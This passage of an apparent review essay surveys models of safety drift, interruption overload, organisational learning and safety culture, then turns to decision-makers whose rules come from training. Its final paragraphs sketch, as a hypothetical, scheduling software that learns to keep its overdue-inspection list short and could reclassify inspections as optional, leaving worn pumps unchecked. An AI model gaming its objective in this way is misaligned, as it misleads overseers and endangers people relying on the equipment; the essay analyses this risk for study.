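Real interruptions do not arrive evenly, so Rudolph and Repenning added random variation to the arrival rate. With a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the simulated system got through a busy spell at about minute sixty. With the same average but twice that variation, the same spell pushed the system past the tipping point, and it collapsed within a few minutes. Quiet spells did not compensate, because they can at most return the crew to normal.

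They then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation, from 10% to 50% of the mean. Average survival time fell exponentially as variation increased. At the lowest level, some systems lasted 78 minutes and others 15,000, entirely because of differences in when the arrivals occurred. An investigator comparing a crew that failed after 78 minutes with one still working after a week might look for a difference in skill or leadership, even though the crews were identical in both.

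How large a surge the system can absorb depends on its spare capacity. In the example, with an average of 8 arrivals a minute, the stable level is about 7 pending and the tipping point is about 23. With 11 arrivals a minute, they are about 13 and 17. Raising the average from 10 to 11 removes more than half of the distance between them. At 11.25 the two points meet, and even the smallest disturbance can cause collapse. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the Vincennes crew was probably close to this condition before the airliner appeared.

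People can cope with overload by dealing with important items first, handling similar ones together or skipping over details. Groups can add members, and organisations can centralise decisions. All of these can move the tipping point further away, but Rudolph and Repenning argue that none is likely to remove it. Reducing the arrivals, where possible, works better. They also point out that the standard advice for novel problems, to step back and question one's assumptions, can be harmful when the problem is the number of items, because the backlog grows while people think.

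Until the tipping point, a crew can cope with a few more interruptions by trying a little harder. Each success makes the crew more confident that extra effort will work the next time, so experience misleads them when they reach the point where it fails.

### Does stress really affect performance like this?

The inverted U comes from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson derived in 1908 by giving mice electric shocks of different strengths as they ran through a maze. Psychologists have since applied the curve to anxiety, motivation, memory and much else in animals and people. Critics doubt that the result holds outside the original experiments and argue that a law applied to so many things must have rather vague terms.

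Rudolph and Repenning accept that the law is controversial and defend a narrower version of it. They say that studies that fail to find the curve often concern chronic stress over weeks or months, such as an unclear role at work, while studies of tasks under severe time pressure tend to support it. Support is stronger when researchers measure performance as the rate of correct responses. That is the measure that matters in the model, because an error leaves the interruption pending.

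They argue that a tipping point exists whenever unresolved interruptions accumulate and the accumulation eventually makes people slower. It doesn't matter exactly where the curve peaks or whether its two sides match, but the eventual decline does matter, because limited capacity alone does not cause the collapse. If the crew in the example levelled off at 11.25 a minute instead of getting worse, then with 21 pending they would still clear slightly more than one extra interruption a minute, and any temporary surge would pass.

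This seems a good reply for cockpits and combat centres. But it makes the model harder to apply to slower overload, because it treats studies covering weeks and months as being about something else. In the NASA simulation, the backlog of incident investigations also reversed a loop, over a much longer period. That reversal needs its own evidence, for instance that overworked investigators cut corners.

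Tenerife can't be used to test the model, because Rudolph and Repenning built the model from Weick's analysis of that accident. They then compared it with other published cases and experiments. They present it as a theory and list what they left out, including novel events and the task people are trying to do when something interrupts them.

### From minutes to years

Drift and overload are different processes. In the pump example, the limit moves over years and nobody is overwhelmed. In the overload model, the rules stay the same, but people who were coping well stop coping within minutes. In both, something builds up without visible harm, and a good record is poor evidence of how much margin remains.

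Drift could also make a system easier to overload. Suppose an airline or a hospital trims its staff a little each year. On most days everyone still copes, but in the overload model the tipping point has moved closer to normal working conditions. A busy spell that would have passed unnoticed ten years earlier can now make the system collapse. Rudolph and Repenning found that the tipping point moves closer when capacity falls, though they did not simulate gradual cuts.

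Other modellers have studied what organisations learn over months and years. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) starts from the observation that many disasters follow smaller incidents of the same kind. The shuttle's O-ring seals had failed nine times before Challenger was lost. Before an explosion killed 26 miners at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia in 1992, many incidents there could have killed people but ended as near misses or lost production.

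Cooke modelled a system in which staff notice, report and investigate incidents, share the lessons and correct the causes. The theory implies that encouraging people to report more incidents can make an organisation safer, because each report is a chance to fix something before it does serious damage. A rising number of reports may therefore be good news. A low number is ambiguous, as it was for NASA's open investigations, and Cooke raises the same doubt about a survey of 36 oil refineries in which some sites reported no spills and supplied no injury data.

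The model leaves out overload, but Cooke takes the work on interruptions as a warning that too many incidents will make a learning system collapse. An organisation therefore has to decide how serious an event must be before staff investigate it. If it sets the threshold too high, it will miss warnings, and if it sets it too low, staff won't have time to investigate properly.

Lyneis and Madnick (2008) combined learning from mistakes with research on safety climate, which looks for features of organisations that predict how safe they are. A more recent model, by Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, adds forgetting. Its stock of organisational knowledge, K, moves towards the firm's current attention to safety, S:

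dK/dt = (S − K) / T.

T is the learning time when attention exceeds knowledge and the forgetting time when knowledge exceeds attention. A second stock, attention, grows only after a serious error and otherwise erodes. As in the NASA models, safety therefore gets less attention the longer nothing goes wrong.

Knowledge then determines the probability of another serious error:

P = γ [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−p(K − χ)))].

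Here γ is the highest possible probability of a serious error, χ is a safety threshold and p is pressure from managers. With γ at 10% and p at 1, an organisation whose knowledge equals the threshold has a 5% chance of a serious error at each draw. Two more units of knowledge reduce this to 1.2%, and two fewer raise it to 8.8%.

The pressure p multiplies the gap between knowledge and the threshold, so doubling it reduces the knowledgeable organisation's risk from 1.2% to about 0.2% and raises the ignorant one's from 8.8% to 9.8%. The reduction is hard to reconcile with the NASA models, in which schedule pressure takes resources away from safety work. A modeller who wanted pressure to be harmful everywhere would need a different equation.

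In their simulations, Liu and Triantis found that a delay in responding to a serious error affected how well the firm learned in later cycles. Firms that concentrated on safety had fewer errors and so accumulated less knowledge from failure. When errors were more volatile, profit-focused firms took more risks. Liu and Triantis say that the model contains no new data and does not test how strong any of these relationships are. It is best read as a check on whether existing theories of learning and forgetting fit together.

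### Measuring practice against an approved risk

A modeller can read the operating point off the screen at any moment, but in a working organisation somebody has to measure it.

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) compare practice with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They call safety drift "practical drift" and define it as a departure of operational safety from the approved level of risk.

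Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a conventional controller keeps it near the centreline. Several barriers, such as monitoring, backup systems and emergency braking, stop it from running off the side of the runway. The safety target might be at most one overrun of this kind per million taxi operations. To get more aircraft through in good weather, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline, or wait longer before disengaging the network. If nothing goes wrong, nobody sees a violation, even though the aircraft now enters situations that the safety case ruled out.

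Counting overruns would reveal this very slowly. Suppose the changes triple the risk, from one to three overruns per million taxi operations. Over 100,000 operations, the chance of seeing no overrun is 90% at the approved risk and 74% at the tripled risk, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the risk hasn't tripled. Denney and Pai therefore divide the overall target among the barriers and give each barrier its own indicator, such as how often the network fails to disengage in a given number of operations. Barriers usually fail more often than aircraft leave the runway, so these counts should reveal a rise in risk sooner.

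Unlike Rasmussen's picture, this approach has units, and managers can use it to check whether they can relax a barrier without exceeding the approved risk. But it measures distance from that approved risk, so if the safety case missed a hazard or overestimated a barrier, the indicators will be wrong too. Denney and Pai offer the taxiing figures as illustrations, not as results from aircraft in service.

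### Tracking a software system's operating point

Software records its own activity in detail, so it is a convenient place to try measuring drift directly. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried this with retries, which are repeated attempts at a failed request. A retry can make the request succeed, but it adds work, and too many can overload a service already under strain. Allowing one more retry is the kind of locally sensible change that Rasmussen had in mind.

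Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a demonstration application while scripted faults interrupted its requests. During the runs, the number of attempts allowed per request rose from two to three. The third attempt let 667 requests succeed after failing twice, but it also added work. The operating point was the mix of first attempts and retries across two kinds of request, and the boundary was a limit on the share of attempts that were retries.

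A single reading of that share can mislead because it doesn't show which way the share is moving. In two of the runs, the share was 16.7% (20 retries for every 100 first attempts), under a limit of 50%. In one run it had just fallen to that level and was moving away from the limit, while in the other it had just risen to that level and was moving towards the limit.

The limit can also move while the system stays where it is. A limit of 50% allows 100 retries for every 100 first attempts, and a limit of 20% allows 25. When Krasnovsky reassessed the second run under the stricter limit, the calculated distance to the boundary fell from 1.394 to 0.193, although the software's behavior had not changed. These distances measure change in the mix of work, not time. Krasnovsky calculates them by assuming that the system keeps moving in its current direction, and has not validated them as forecasts.

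Keeping the measurements comparable mattered a great deal. When engineers split, replace or merge software components, a counter may stop counting the same thing. A version of the observer that ignored such changes could make only 129 of 362 assessments and got 80 of those right. Versions that followed the changes made 304, all correctly. Much of this benefit came from careful bookkeeping, since a version that tracked plain percentages did as well as one that used more elaborate geometry.

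The geometry may help with a different task, noticing gradual change early. In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky slowly shifted processor time between components in 250 runs and compared each with a matched run in which nothing changed. One detector used each component's share of processor use. The other used logarithms of ratios between shares, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both detected all 250 shifts. The log-ratio detector was earlier in 207 runs, tied in 40 and later in three, with an average lead of 50 seconds.

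The log-ratio detector also raised more false alarms, nine against six, in the runs where nothing had changed. With a stricter threshold that made the false alarms equal, its average lead fell to about 39 seconds. Krasnovsky chose that threshold after seeing the results and cautions that equal counts in this sample do not prove equal false-alarm rates in general. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the log-ratios from the effect of the detector's other parts.

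The retry runs lasted just over three minutes each, and their faults and changes were scripted, so they provide little evidence about drift over years. The limits were also declared policies, and Krasnovsky has not established that crossing one leads to exhausted resources or a failed service. A service could fail while staying within its retry limit, or exceed the limit without harm. Krasnovsky also did not measure the pressures that lead engineers to allow another retry. Earlier warning does not guarantee a better outcome either. In an earlier study that Krasnovsky cites, intervening sooner brought only an inconclusive reduction in the time a service spent violating its targets.

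## What do agent-based models of safety at work add?

Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a worn screw thread in its tail gave way. When Douglas launched the design in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the thread every 300 to 350 flight hours. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models* (2004), traces how airlines, regulators and manufacturers lengthened this interval. It was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the limit became eight months, which at Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 flight hours. After 1985 no step added more than 60%, and each year without an accident made the last extension look safe.

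Investigators often describe such an organisation as layers of defence with holes in them. Dekker objected that this records the hole (the interval was too long) but not how sensible people came to agree on it. "Structuralist models are static," he wrote, and he wanted models of how the holes form. He was criticising the layers-and-holes picture and accounts of accidents as chains of events, not system dynamics. He thought Leveson's control models could partly explain how the holes form, but he also wanted to know how groups of people gather knowledge and come to regard a decision as rational.

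Agent-based models look well suited to that, because a modeller can give each simulated person beliefs that change with what colleagues say and do. Four models of real types of workplace do part of what Dekker wanted by showing how habits and attitudes spread through a workforce, but they mostly don't show where the pressure comes from or how close the organisation is to an accident.

### Nine years in an aircraft maintenance company

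Passenier, Mols and colleagues (2016) simulated technicians who repair aircraft in *Modeling safety culture as a socially emergent phenomenon*. They based the simulation on their own interviews and on an ethnography by Atak and Kingma, for which Atak had studied a maintenance company from the inside.

After a takeover in 2001, the company had 35 employees, including 20 technicians who had worked there before the takeover, the "old guard". When managers pushed for speed, the old guard followed every procedure, which slowed the work. From 2004 the company won large customers and grew quickly, and the old guard gradually left. Technicians worked double shifts and had some close calls. In one case, a manager made a technician install an old part instead of waiting for the right one. From 2008 a new technical director gave the safety department more power and managed the workload through planning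 instead of pressure.

In the model, each technician has two numbers between 0 and 1. Performance effort is how hard the technician works to meet the schedule, and safety effort is how closely he or she follows safety standards. A maintenance manager demands a certain performance effort, a safety department demands a certain safety effort, and the technician moves towards each demand:

change in e = α γ (d − e) Δt.

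Here e is the technician's current effort, d is the demand, γ is the influence of whoever makes the demand, α is the speed of response and Δt is the time step.

For example, on a night shift in the growth years, the manager demands a performance effort of 0.8 from a new technician who is at 0.6. With an influence of 0.9, a response speed of 0.8 and an illustrative time step of 0.1, the change is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0144, so the technician moves to about 0.614. The safety department also demands 0.8, but its influence in those years was at most 0.3 and the response speed was 0.4. If the technician's safety effort is also 0.6 and the department's influence is 0.2, the change is only 0.0016. The manager therefore changes the technician's effort nine times as much across the same gap, and does so every ten minutes, whereas the safety department acts five times a shift.

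Technicians on the same shift also influence each other every five minutes, through a similar formula. Once a technician's performance effort passes about 0.7, the maximum safety effort they can give falls steeply.

Passenier and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times. Safety effort was high but uneven in the early years, while the old guard resisted and newcomers copied them. It collapsed when only two of the old guard were left, and settled at about 0.25 even though the safety department still demanded 0.8. The early effort depended on twenty people who were using the rulebook in a dispute with their managers, though an observer at the time could have mistaken it for a strong safety culture.

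The late timing may partly result from how the model combines people's influence. A group's influence grows more slowly than its size, so twenty colleagues have about 3.3 times the influence of one, and ten have about 2.5 times. Losing the first half of the old guard therefore reduces its influence by only a quarter.

In the last period, safety effort recovered to about 0.6, even though the safety department had lowered its demand from 0.8 to 0.7. By then the manager was asking for less speed and the department had more influence, so technicians could meet both demands at once.

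Three variations tested what mattered:

- With an old guard that barely resisted, safety effort was lower in the early years. The company gained less production from this than a manager might expect.
- With a powerful safety department from the start but the same conflicting demands, safety effort improved only slightly.
- When shifts were mixed at random, safety effort rose a little. The effect was small because the simulated shifts hardly differed to begin with.

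The second result is the most useful for a manager, because giving the safety department more power is an obvious remedy. But the result follows fairly directly from the assumed ceiling on safety effort, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

The simulated pattern resembled the one in the ethnography, which was the main test, and it also appeared in each of 200 further runs with varied settings. But Passenier and colleagues had taken the settings from that same ethnography, separately for each period, and had to turn written descriptions into numbers. For instance, they explain why the lower limit of the manager's influence should be 0.85 and not 0.9. They call the model explanatory, not predictive, which seems right.

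The simulation also does only part of what Dekker wanted. The collapse of safety effort emerges from many small adjustments by individuals, but the modellers put in the rising demand for speed by hand, at the right date. At Alaska Airlines, years without an accident helped to justify the next extension. In the simulation, a year without an accident doesn't change what the manager demands, and neither would a near miss. Passenier and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is missing and say their data were not detailed enough to include it.

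### A check that takes two or three minutes

Before an aircraft arrives at its stand, ground staff are supposed to look for loose objects that its engines could suck in. Sharpanskykh and Haest (2016), in *An agent-based model to study compliance with safety regulations*, studied an airline ground service company where staff often skipped this check. The company had begun to record violations and show employees the results, but the number of safety occurrences did not fall.

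Each simulated team has a leader and four employees, and one manager oversees all the teams. Each time an aircraft is due, an employee weighs doing the check against skipping it, using a method from the psychologist Victor Vroom's expectancy theory. For each possible result, the employee multiplies how likely it seems by how much it would help or harm some goal and by how much that goal matters.

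For example, suppose an employee thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the check will prevent damage, rates its effectiveness at 0.5 and gives being good at the job an importance of 0.7. This adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175 to the motivation to check. If the employee also sees a 0.5 chance of losing time, with a slight effect of −0.1 on the same goal, this subtracts 0.035. The full model has more weights and about a dozen such results, including reprimands and what colleagues will think. The total affects only the probability that the employee does the check.

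Colleagues' opinions can also discourage safe behavior. In the field study, teams that arrived late to a waiting aircraft skipped the check to save time, and anyone who insisted on doing it could expect criticism from the others. A frequent comment was that most aircraft would no longer leave on time if staff followed all the rules.

#### How a team's beliefs converge

Employees revise their beliefs after seeing what happens and after talking to each other, and expressive people have more influence in these conversations. In one simulated team, an expressive leader who took risks seriously convinced the others that the check prevents damage. In another, the leader was just as cautious but quiet, and two expressive risk-takers moved their colleagues towards the opposite belief. Managers at the company recognised both kinds of team.

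Sharpanskykh and Haest also model habit. An employee who repeats the same routine becomes less open to new information over about two months, until a change in the rules or in supervision makes them think again. But in the printed equation for how beliefs spread, the listener's openness appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. If the simulation used exactly that equation, employees set in their habits would absorb colleagues' opinions as quickly as anyone else.

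#### What happened when supervision ended

The simulation followed a real sequence of events. At first managers exercised little control. After a run of safety occurrences they supervised closely for eight weeks, then gradually relaxed their supervision. In the model, the chance of a reprimand from the team leader rose from 5% to 33% during the strict period, and the chance of one from the manager rose from 5% to 11%. Managers also talked to staff much more about safety.

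In the model, employees' motivation to check rose during the strict weeks and then gradually fell back. The company's records showed a similar pattern over four quarters, with few checks in the first, a sharp rise in the second, a similar level in the third and a decline in the fourth. Sharpanskykh and Haest had not used these records to set up the model, so comparing against them is a stronger test than comparing against the data they did use. The simulated and recorded figures did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

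However, the records cover only four quarters, and the dates and strength of the supervision were inputs to the model. A one-line model in which people do the check when someone is watching would also have produced a rise and a fall. The records therefore support the conclusion that supervision wore off, but they provide little evidence about whether the reason was the mechanism in Vroom's theory, talkative colleagues or habits.

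Sharpanskykh and Haest ran 3,000 simulations with varied inputs to see which beliefs mattered most. The belief that the check really prevents damage mattered most by far, followed by the belief that it takes time. They recommend that managers explain the reasons for a rule instead of only repeating it. Reprimands mattered little, partly because the modellers had given them only a narrow range of low values. When they let the beliefs vary over the whole scale, reprimands from colleagues and team leaders ranked higher, so the ranking depends on the range allowed for each input.

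### When nothing happens, the next risk looks smaller

One model of building sites does include a feedback from quiet periods to risk-taking. In *Impact of the Strictness and Cohesiveness of Management Feedback*, Choi and Lee simulated 200 construction workers in twenty crews over 150 days. Each worker has a level of acceptable risk, estimates how dangerous a hazard is when they meet one, and goes ahead if the estimate is below that level.

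The level of risk a worker finds acceptable depends on the worker's own attitude and on what the crew and management seem to accept, which workers infer from behaviour. If a crewmate takes a risk, others conclude that he finds it acceptable. A worker who does something unsafe learns that the risk is too high for management if a manager objects, and that management accepts it if nobody does.

Suppose a hazard has a true risk of 0.5 and a confident roofer sees it as 0.4. He accepts risks up to 0.45, so he goes ahead. An accident or near miss would make him more cautious. If nothing happens, he becomes a little bolder, which Choi and Lee call "optimistic recovery". If the site manager says nothing and the roofer's crewmates have been watching, then three separate influences raise the level of risk that people on the site accept, without anyone deciding to relax the standard.

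This resembles the invented plant where managers kept moving the inspection limit towards what the crews actually did, except that here each worker has a private limit. It is also the closest any of the four models comes to the process Dekker described.

Stricter feedback from managers generally reduced unsafe behaviour, but the size of the effect depended on how risky the site was. On low-risk sites, only very strict feedback made much difference, presumably because most hazards there were small enough for a moderately strict manager to let pass. On medium-risk sites, lenient feedback had a limited effect. On high-risk sites, very strict feedback was little better than strict feedback.

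Choi and Lee also tested the effect of consistent feedback by keeping the average strictness at 0.7 and varying the range around it. Workers behaved less safely when strictness ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 than when feedback was more uniform. Choi and Lee recommend at least a medium level of agreement among those who give feedback.

They checked whether the model reproduced known findings about construction workers, including that workers who identify with the project pay more attention to management and less to their crew. But they had written that finding into the formula for acceptable risk, using an earlier survey by Choi and colleagues, so reproducing it shows little more than that the program works as intended. They did not use data from building sites to test how quickly workers become bolder after a lucky escape, although the speed of drift in the model depends on it.

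### Do controllers report what they see?

Stroeve, Sharpanskykh and Kirwan (2011), in *Agent-based organizational modelling for analysis of safety culture*, ran the most demanding test. They modelled a West European air navigation service provider, which runs air traffic control. Controllers there must report safety occurrences, such as two aircraft coming too close together, and the model simulates whether they do.

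A controller who sees an occurrence decides whether to report it, again by Vroom's method. A report goes to the supervisor and then to an investigator, who may send back an explanation or recommend a change. Controllers become more convinced that reporting improves safety when they see results from earlier reports, and less convinced when feedback arrives late or never. They also learn from rewards and reprimands given to others on their shift, and from what colleagues tell them during breaks.

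The model produces eight indicators, including the share of observed occurrences that controllers report and how committed to safety they think their managers are. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation where Kirwan worked, had separately surveyed 222 of the provider's staff. Before seeing the survey results, Stroeve and colleagues matched the questions to the indicators and decided what would count as low, medium or high. Seven of the eight indicators had matching questions.

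#### A blind prediction that failed

In the first round, the modellers set the inputs from company documents, general literature and interviews, including ones with a safety manager and an incident investigator at the provider. The model's estimates were too optimistic for six of the seven indicators. For example, controllers' view of their supervisors' commitment to safety fell in the high class in the model but in the low class in the survey.

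They then used other answers from the same survey to revise the inputs, most of which went down. Controllers' influence over safety activities, for instance, fell from 0.7 to 0.5. With the revised inputs, six of the seven indicators matched.

Stroeve and colleagues see this agreement as a positive sign for the model's structure, but note that people who answer one set of questions negatively will probably answer another set the same way. The survey placed six indicators in the medium class and one in the low class. The revised model placed all seven in the medium class, so the agreement is even weaker evidence, because guessing "medium" every time would have matched the survey equally well.

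The failed prediction is arguably more informative than the successful one. The safety manager, the investigator and the official documents together gave a more favourable picture of the organisation than its staff did. A safety model of any kind is likely to have the same bias if it is built mainly from interviews with managers.

#### What would improve reporting?

In a third round, Stroeve and colleagues ran 8,000 simulations, each covering three years, to find which inputs most affected the indicators. The number of controllers affected all eight indicators. Supervisors' management skills and the number of safety investigators came next. Formal protection of confidentiality had no detectable effect, which is surprising because distrust of confidentiality was among the problems they had collected at the start.

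They compared the eight most influential factors with what staff had said in workshops. With the help of those who had run the survey, they judged the agreement good for six and partial for two. One of the partial matches was the model's top factor. Staff said there was no shortage of controllers at the time, because traffic had fallen, though there might be one in an emergency or in the long run. In the workshops, staff also explained why something was a problem, which the model could not do. They said, for example, that the provider still chose supervisors by an outdated job profile.

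Any model of reporting also faces the problem that workers may not report conditions they consider normal, as in Dekker's account of Flight 261. The mechanic who last greased the screw had started wearing a head lamp because he often did the job outdoors at night. Mechanics had to work through access panels that barely had room for one hand. None of them reported these conditions, because they had always done the job this way. Dekker argues that in very safe industries, accidents follow normal work rather than incidents. In the air traffic model, good reporting means that controllers report most of the occurrences they notice. They could report every one and still omit the conditions that matter, if nobody regards those conditions as occurrences.

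### None of the four locates the safety boundary

None of these models contains Rasmussen's safety boundary.

- In the air traffic model, the indicators measure reporting and attitudes, and no aircraft collide.
- In the ground-crew model, employees can see damage occur after a skipped check, but the result is a rate of compliance. It shows compliance falling after supervision ends, not how far it can fall before an engine fails.
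- In the maintenance model, the steep ceiling at a performance effort of about 0.7 looks like a boundary, but it limits how carefully a hurried technician can work. A safety effort of 0.25 does not correspond to any number of crashes.
- In the construction model, unsafe acts can cause accidents, with a probability that depends on the hazard. The moving limit in that model is what workers accept, which is a different thing from what is safe.

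Modellers can calculate the tipping point in Rudolph and Repenning's overload model from its equations. With the agent-based model of the organisation, they can tell that practice is getting worse, but not how much margin is left. Stroeve and colleagues suggest linking it to TOPAZ, a separate method already used in air traffic research, which simulates pilots, controllers and equipment interacting in particular traffic situations. Repeated runs yield accident probabilities, typically between one in ten billion and one in ten million. If the model of the organisation set how carefully the simulated controllers work, a modeller could in principle estimate how much a decline in safety culture changes the risk of collision.

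### What averages hide, and what individuals cost

Sharpanskykh and Stroeve (2011), in *An agent-based approach for structured modeling, analysis and improvement of safety culture*, criticise the NASA models for giving the whole organisation one value for "fear of reporting", even though fear differs from person to person. An invented example shows why this can matter. Suppose controllers report incidents only if their fear is below 0.4. In one organisation, everyone's fear is 0.5, so nobody reports. In another, half the staff are at 0.2 and half at 0.8, so half of them report, although the average is still 0.5. A campaign that lowers everyone's fear by 0.15 would get everyone in the first organisation to report, but would not change who reports in the second.

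A single equation for the company's average belief would also leave out who works with whom, so it could not show differences between teams or within them. The two ground crews with equally cautious leaders ended up with opposite beliefs because the teams differed in which members were expressive. When Sharpanskykh and Haest tried teams of seven and ten, clusters of people with similar behaviour formed within the larger teams.

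How much an aggregate model loses depends on the question. In the maintenance study, average effort hardly varied between runs (the standard deviation was below 0.03), so a few system dynamics equations, with one stock of old-guard technicians and another of newcomers, might have produced almost the same curve. Stroeve and colleagues concede that it is reasonable, and simpler, to model safety culture in aggregate because people share it. Modeling individuals is likely to help most in small groups, where one loud or stubborn person can change the outcome.

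Agent-based models need a lot of data. The air traffic model has 23 input variables for one process at one organisation, plus the weights that connect beliefs to each other. Stroeve and colleagues warn that many of these values will be uncertain. For the ground-crew model, even after a year-long ethnographic study, the modellers could place most beliefs only in broad classes of low, medium or high. They then gave each simulated employee random values from within those ranges. The individuals in these models therefore represent plausible members of the workforce rather than actual employees, and the accuracy of the extra detail depends on the ranges.

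System dynamics models also need uncertain numbers, such as the NASA models' curves for morale and perceived success. But a modeller can add budgets, staffing and ageing equipment to them with a few more stocks, whereas the agent-based models covered one decision or one group of workers and mostly took the wider pressures as given.

Some problems call for both kinds of model. The thread on Flight 261 wore down a little with every flight, which a single stock can represent. A series of small committees set the greasing interval, each with changing membership and incomplete information. To simulate how they came to extend the interval from 300 hours to 2,550, a modeller would probably need agents who learn from the absence of accidents, as the construction workers do, and who can also change the rules.

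## What kinds of decision-maker can these models hold?

To simulate the committees that kept extending Alaska Airlines' greasing interval, a modeller would have to write a formula for how they decide. The managers, technicians and controllers in the models described so far all consist of such formulas. Sterman (1986), in *Testing Behavioral Simulation Models by Direct Experiment*, gives a typical one for a factory:

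desired production = expected orders + (desired stock − actual stock) / time to correct the gap.

If a pump manufacturer expects orders for 100 pumps a week, wants 400 in stock, has 340 and corrects gaps over six weeks, it will aim to make 110 this week. Perhaps nobody at the factory has ever done this sum, but Sterman treats the formula as an acceptable simplification of many separate decisions. It should describe what people do, including their mistakes, rather than what they ought to do.

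The formula also contains a preference. If a factory always moves its stock back towards 400 pumps, its managers presumably find both larger and smaller stocks costly. The modeler supplied this preference, and past production figures can't confirm it because they record what people decided but not why.

### Intended rationality

Morecroft (1981) argued in *System Dynamics* that system dynamics models implicitly assume bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people decide sensibly within the limits of what they know and can work out. A modeller who doesn't assume that people choose the best possible action needs another way to reject bad decision formulas. Morecroft (1983), in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, used bounded rationality to develop a test of intended rationality, in which the modeller checks whether a decision rule makes sense given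 what the person sees and is trying to do. The modeller disconnects the rule from the rest of the model, puts it in a simple setting and checks that it achieves its purpose. Dulac and colleagues used this test on the NASA submodels.

Morecroft's example is a sales force. Market managers set the monthly target by adding 5% to roughly the average of the past twelve months' sales. They have promised their superiors only the average, so the extra 5% protects them if the sales force falls short. Salespeople who fall behind the target work overtime, up to 40% above their standard hours. Then the market becomes harder, and each sale takes 90 hours of work instead of 60.

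Each rule works when Morecroft tests it alone. If the target stays fixed, salespeople raise their overtime from 10% to almost 40%, mostly within two months. If overtime can't rise, managers lower the target, making more than 60% of the necessary adjustment within a year.

The rules fail when Morecroft connects them and also lets long hours and missed targets lower morale. At first, overtime props up sales and hides part of the decline from the managers, so they lower the target more slowly. Demoralised salespeople then sell less despite working longer. The managers mistake this for a weaker market, and their cautious cuts leave the target too high. Sales keep falling until month 20, and the organisation sells well below its potential for more than two years. None of this happens if the time per sale rises by only 20%.

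The test suits people who muddle through, because they usually have a limited job, a few figures to look at and a purpose they can explain. It also fits Rasmussen's description of drift, in which sensible people produce a disaster together. But the test is easy to pass. Adding 5% to last year's sales and adding 10% are both sensible rules, and the test can't show which one the company's manager actually uses.

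Sterman therefore proposed a further check in which volunteers take the simulated manager's place, with the same information and incentives, and decide however they like. If their decisions match the formula's output, this supports the formula in that setting, although the modeller may still have described the setting wrongly.

### From written rules to learned goals

Decision-makers in a simulation differ in how much of their behaviour the modeller specifies. The table starts with the kind whose behaviour the modeller specifies most fully.

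| Kind of decision-maker | What the modeller must supply | What the simulation works out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed rule | The formula and its numbers, including any target | Effects on backlogs, staffing, risk and so on |
| 2. Fixed rule with a moving target | The formula, the starting target and how the target moves | The target over time, and the effects |
| 3. Policy trained on a fixed reward | The reward, what the component can observe and do, and the training procedure | The rule, and the effects |
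| 4. Policy trained on a reward model that developers retrain | How people judge the component's work, what changes their judgements, and when and how retraining happens | The reward, the rule, and the effects |
| 5. Component with a learned goal that people can only infer from behaviour | Several candidate goals, and how well each fits the behaviour so far | A separate set of effects for each candidate |

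A planner at a plant might decide each week which pump inspections to carry out and which to postpone. If she follows a fixed rule, she might schedule the 20 inspections due that week plus a quarter of any overdue ones, so with 12 overdue she schedules 23. She uses the same formula every week, even as her schedule changes.

### Eroding goals

A moving target is the classic explanation of how standards erode. Suppose the plant's standard is 100 inspections a month completed on time, and the crews are stuck at 80. Each month, managers lower the standard by a fifth of the gap between it and actual performance:

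new standard = standard + 0.2 × (80 − standard).

The standard falls to 96 inspections after one month, 92.8 after two and 90.2 after three. After ten months it is 82.1, so the shortfall that managers report has shrunk from 20 inspections to about two, although the crews complete no more inspections than before.

In this example, the standard can't fall below 80 because performance stays there. If the crews instead always completed 80% of whatever the standard was, the standard would keep falling by 4% every month. This is the same loop as in the plant where managers kept extending the inspection interval towards what crews actually did.

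*A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations* (Barlas and Yasarcan, 2007) distinguishes the goal management states from the implicit goal people work towards. When the implicit goal follows only past performance, it erodes and the improvement programme fails. When people give equal weight to the stated goal and past performance, the implicit goal drops at first, then recovers, and performance eventually reaches the stated goal.

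With the same equal weights, the plant's standard would settle at 90 if the crews could do no more than 80. If they could improve, a standard above their current performance would keep raising that performance until both reached 100. Barlas and Yasarcan considered this guaranteed recovery unrealistic, so they added deadlines and the frustration people feel when they expect to miss them.

Marais and Leveson describe the safety version of this loop as one of the archetypes in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*. Their remedy is again an outside standard. They also describe a less obvious form of erosion, in which the goal stays the same but managers keep postponing the deadline.

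A decision-maker can have a moving target without having a trained objective. A manager whose standard has slipped from 100 to 82 accepts fewer on-time inspections, but they are still what she values. The modeller also wrote the formula that moves her standard, and nothing in it could make her start to value something else instead, such as uninterrupted production.

### When training supplies the rule

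Suppose the plant replaces the planner with software. Its developers train it to earn one point for every hour the plant runs and to lose 100 points for every pump failure. The modeller can write down this training reward but not the resulting schedule. Training might produce a policy that postpones inspections of new pumps and never of old ones, even though nobody chose that rule. A modeller who has the finished network could put it into the simulation. But to predict how a later version will behave, she would still need the reward and the training procedure.

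The developers could also use a reward model trained on supervisors' comparisons of schedules. At first the supervisors reject any schedule that postpones an inspection of an old pump. After a year without failures, they begin to prefer schedules that keep production going. The developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, then retrain the policy to score well on it. This goes further than a slipping standard because it changes what the software is trained to do. Drift models already describe how a quiet year changes people's attitudes, but the modeller would also have to describe how retraining carries those changes into the software.

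With either kind of reward, the software may end up like the chatbot that aimed at thank-yous. Suppose it learned to keep the list of overdue inspections short, because short lists went with few failures during training. Its schedules would look much like those of software that aims to keep failures low. If the plant later lets it reclassify inspections as optional, it could shorten the list that way and leave worn pumps unchecked.

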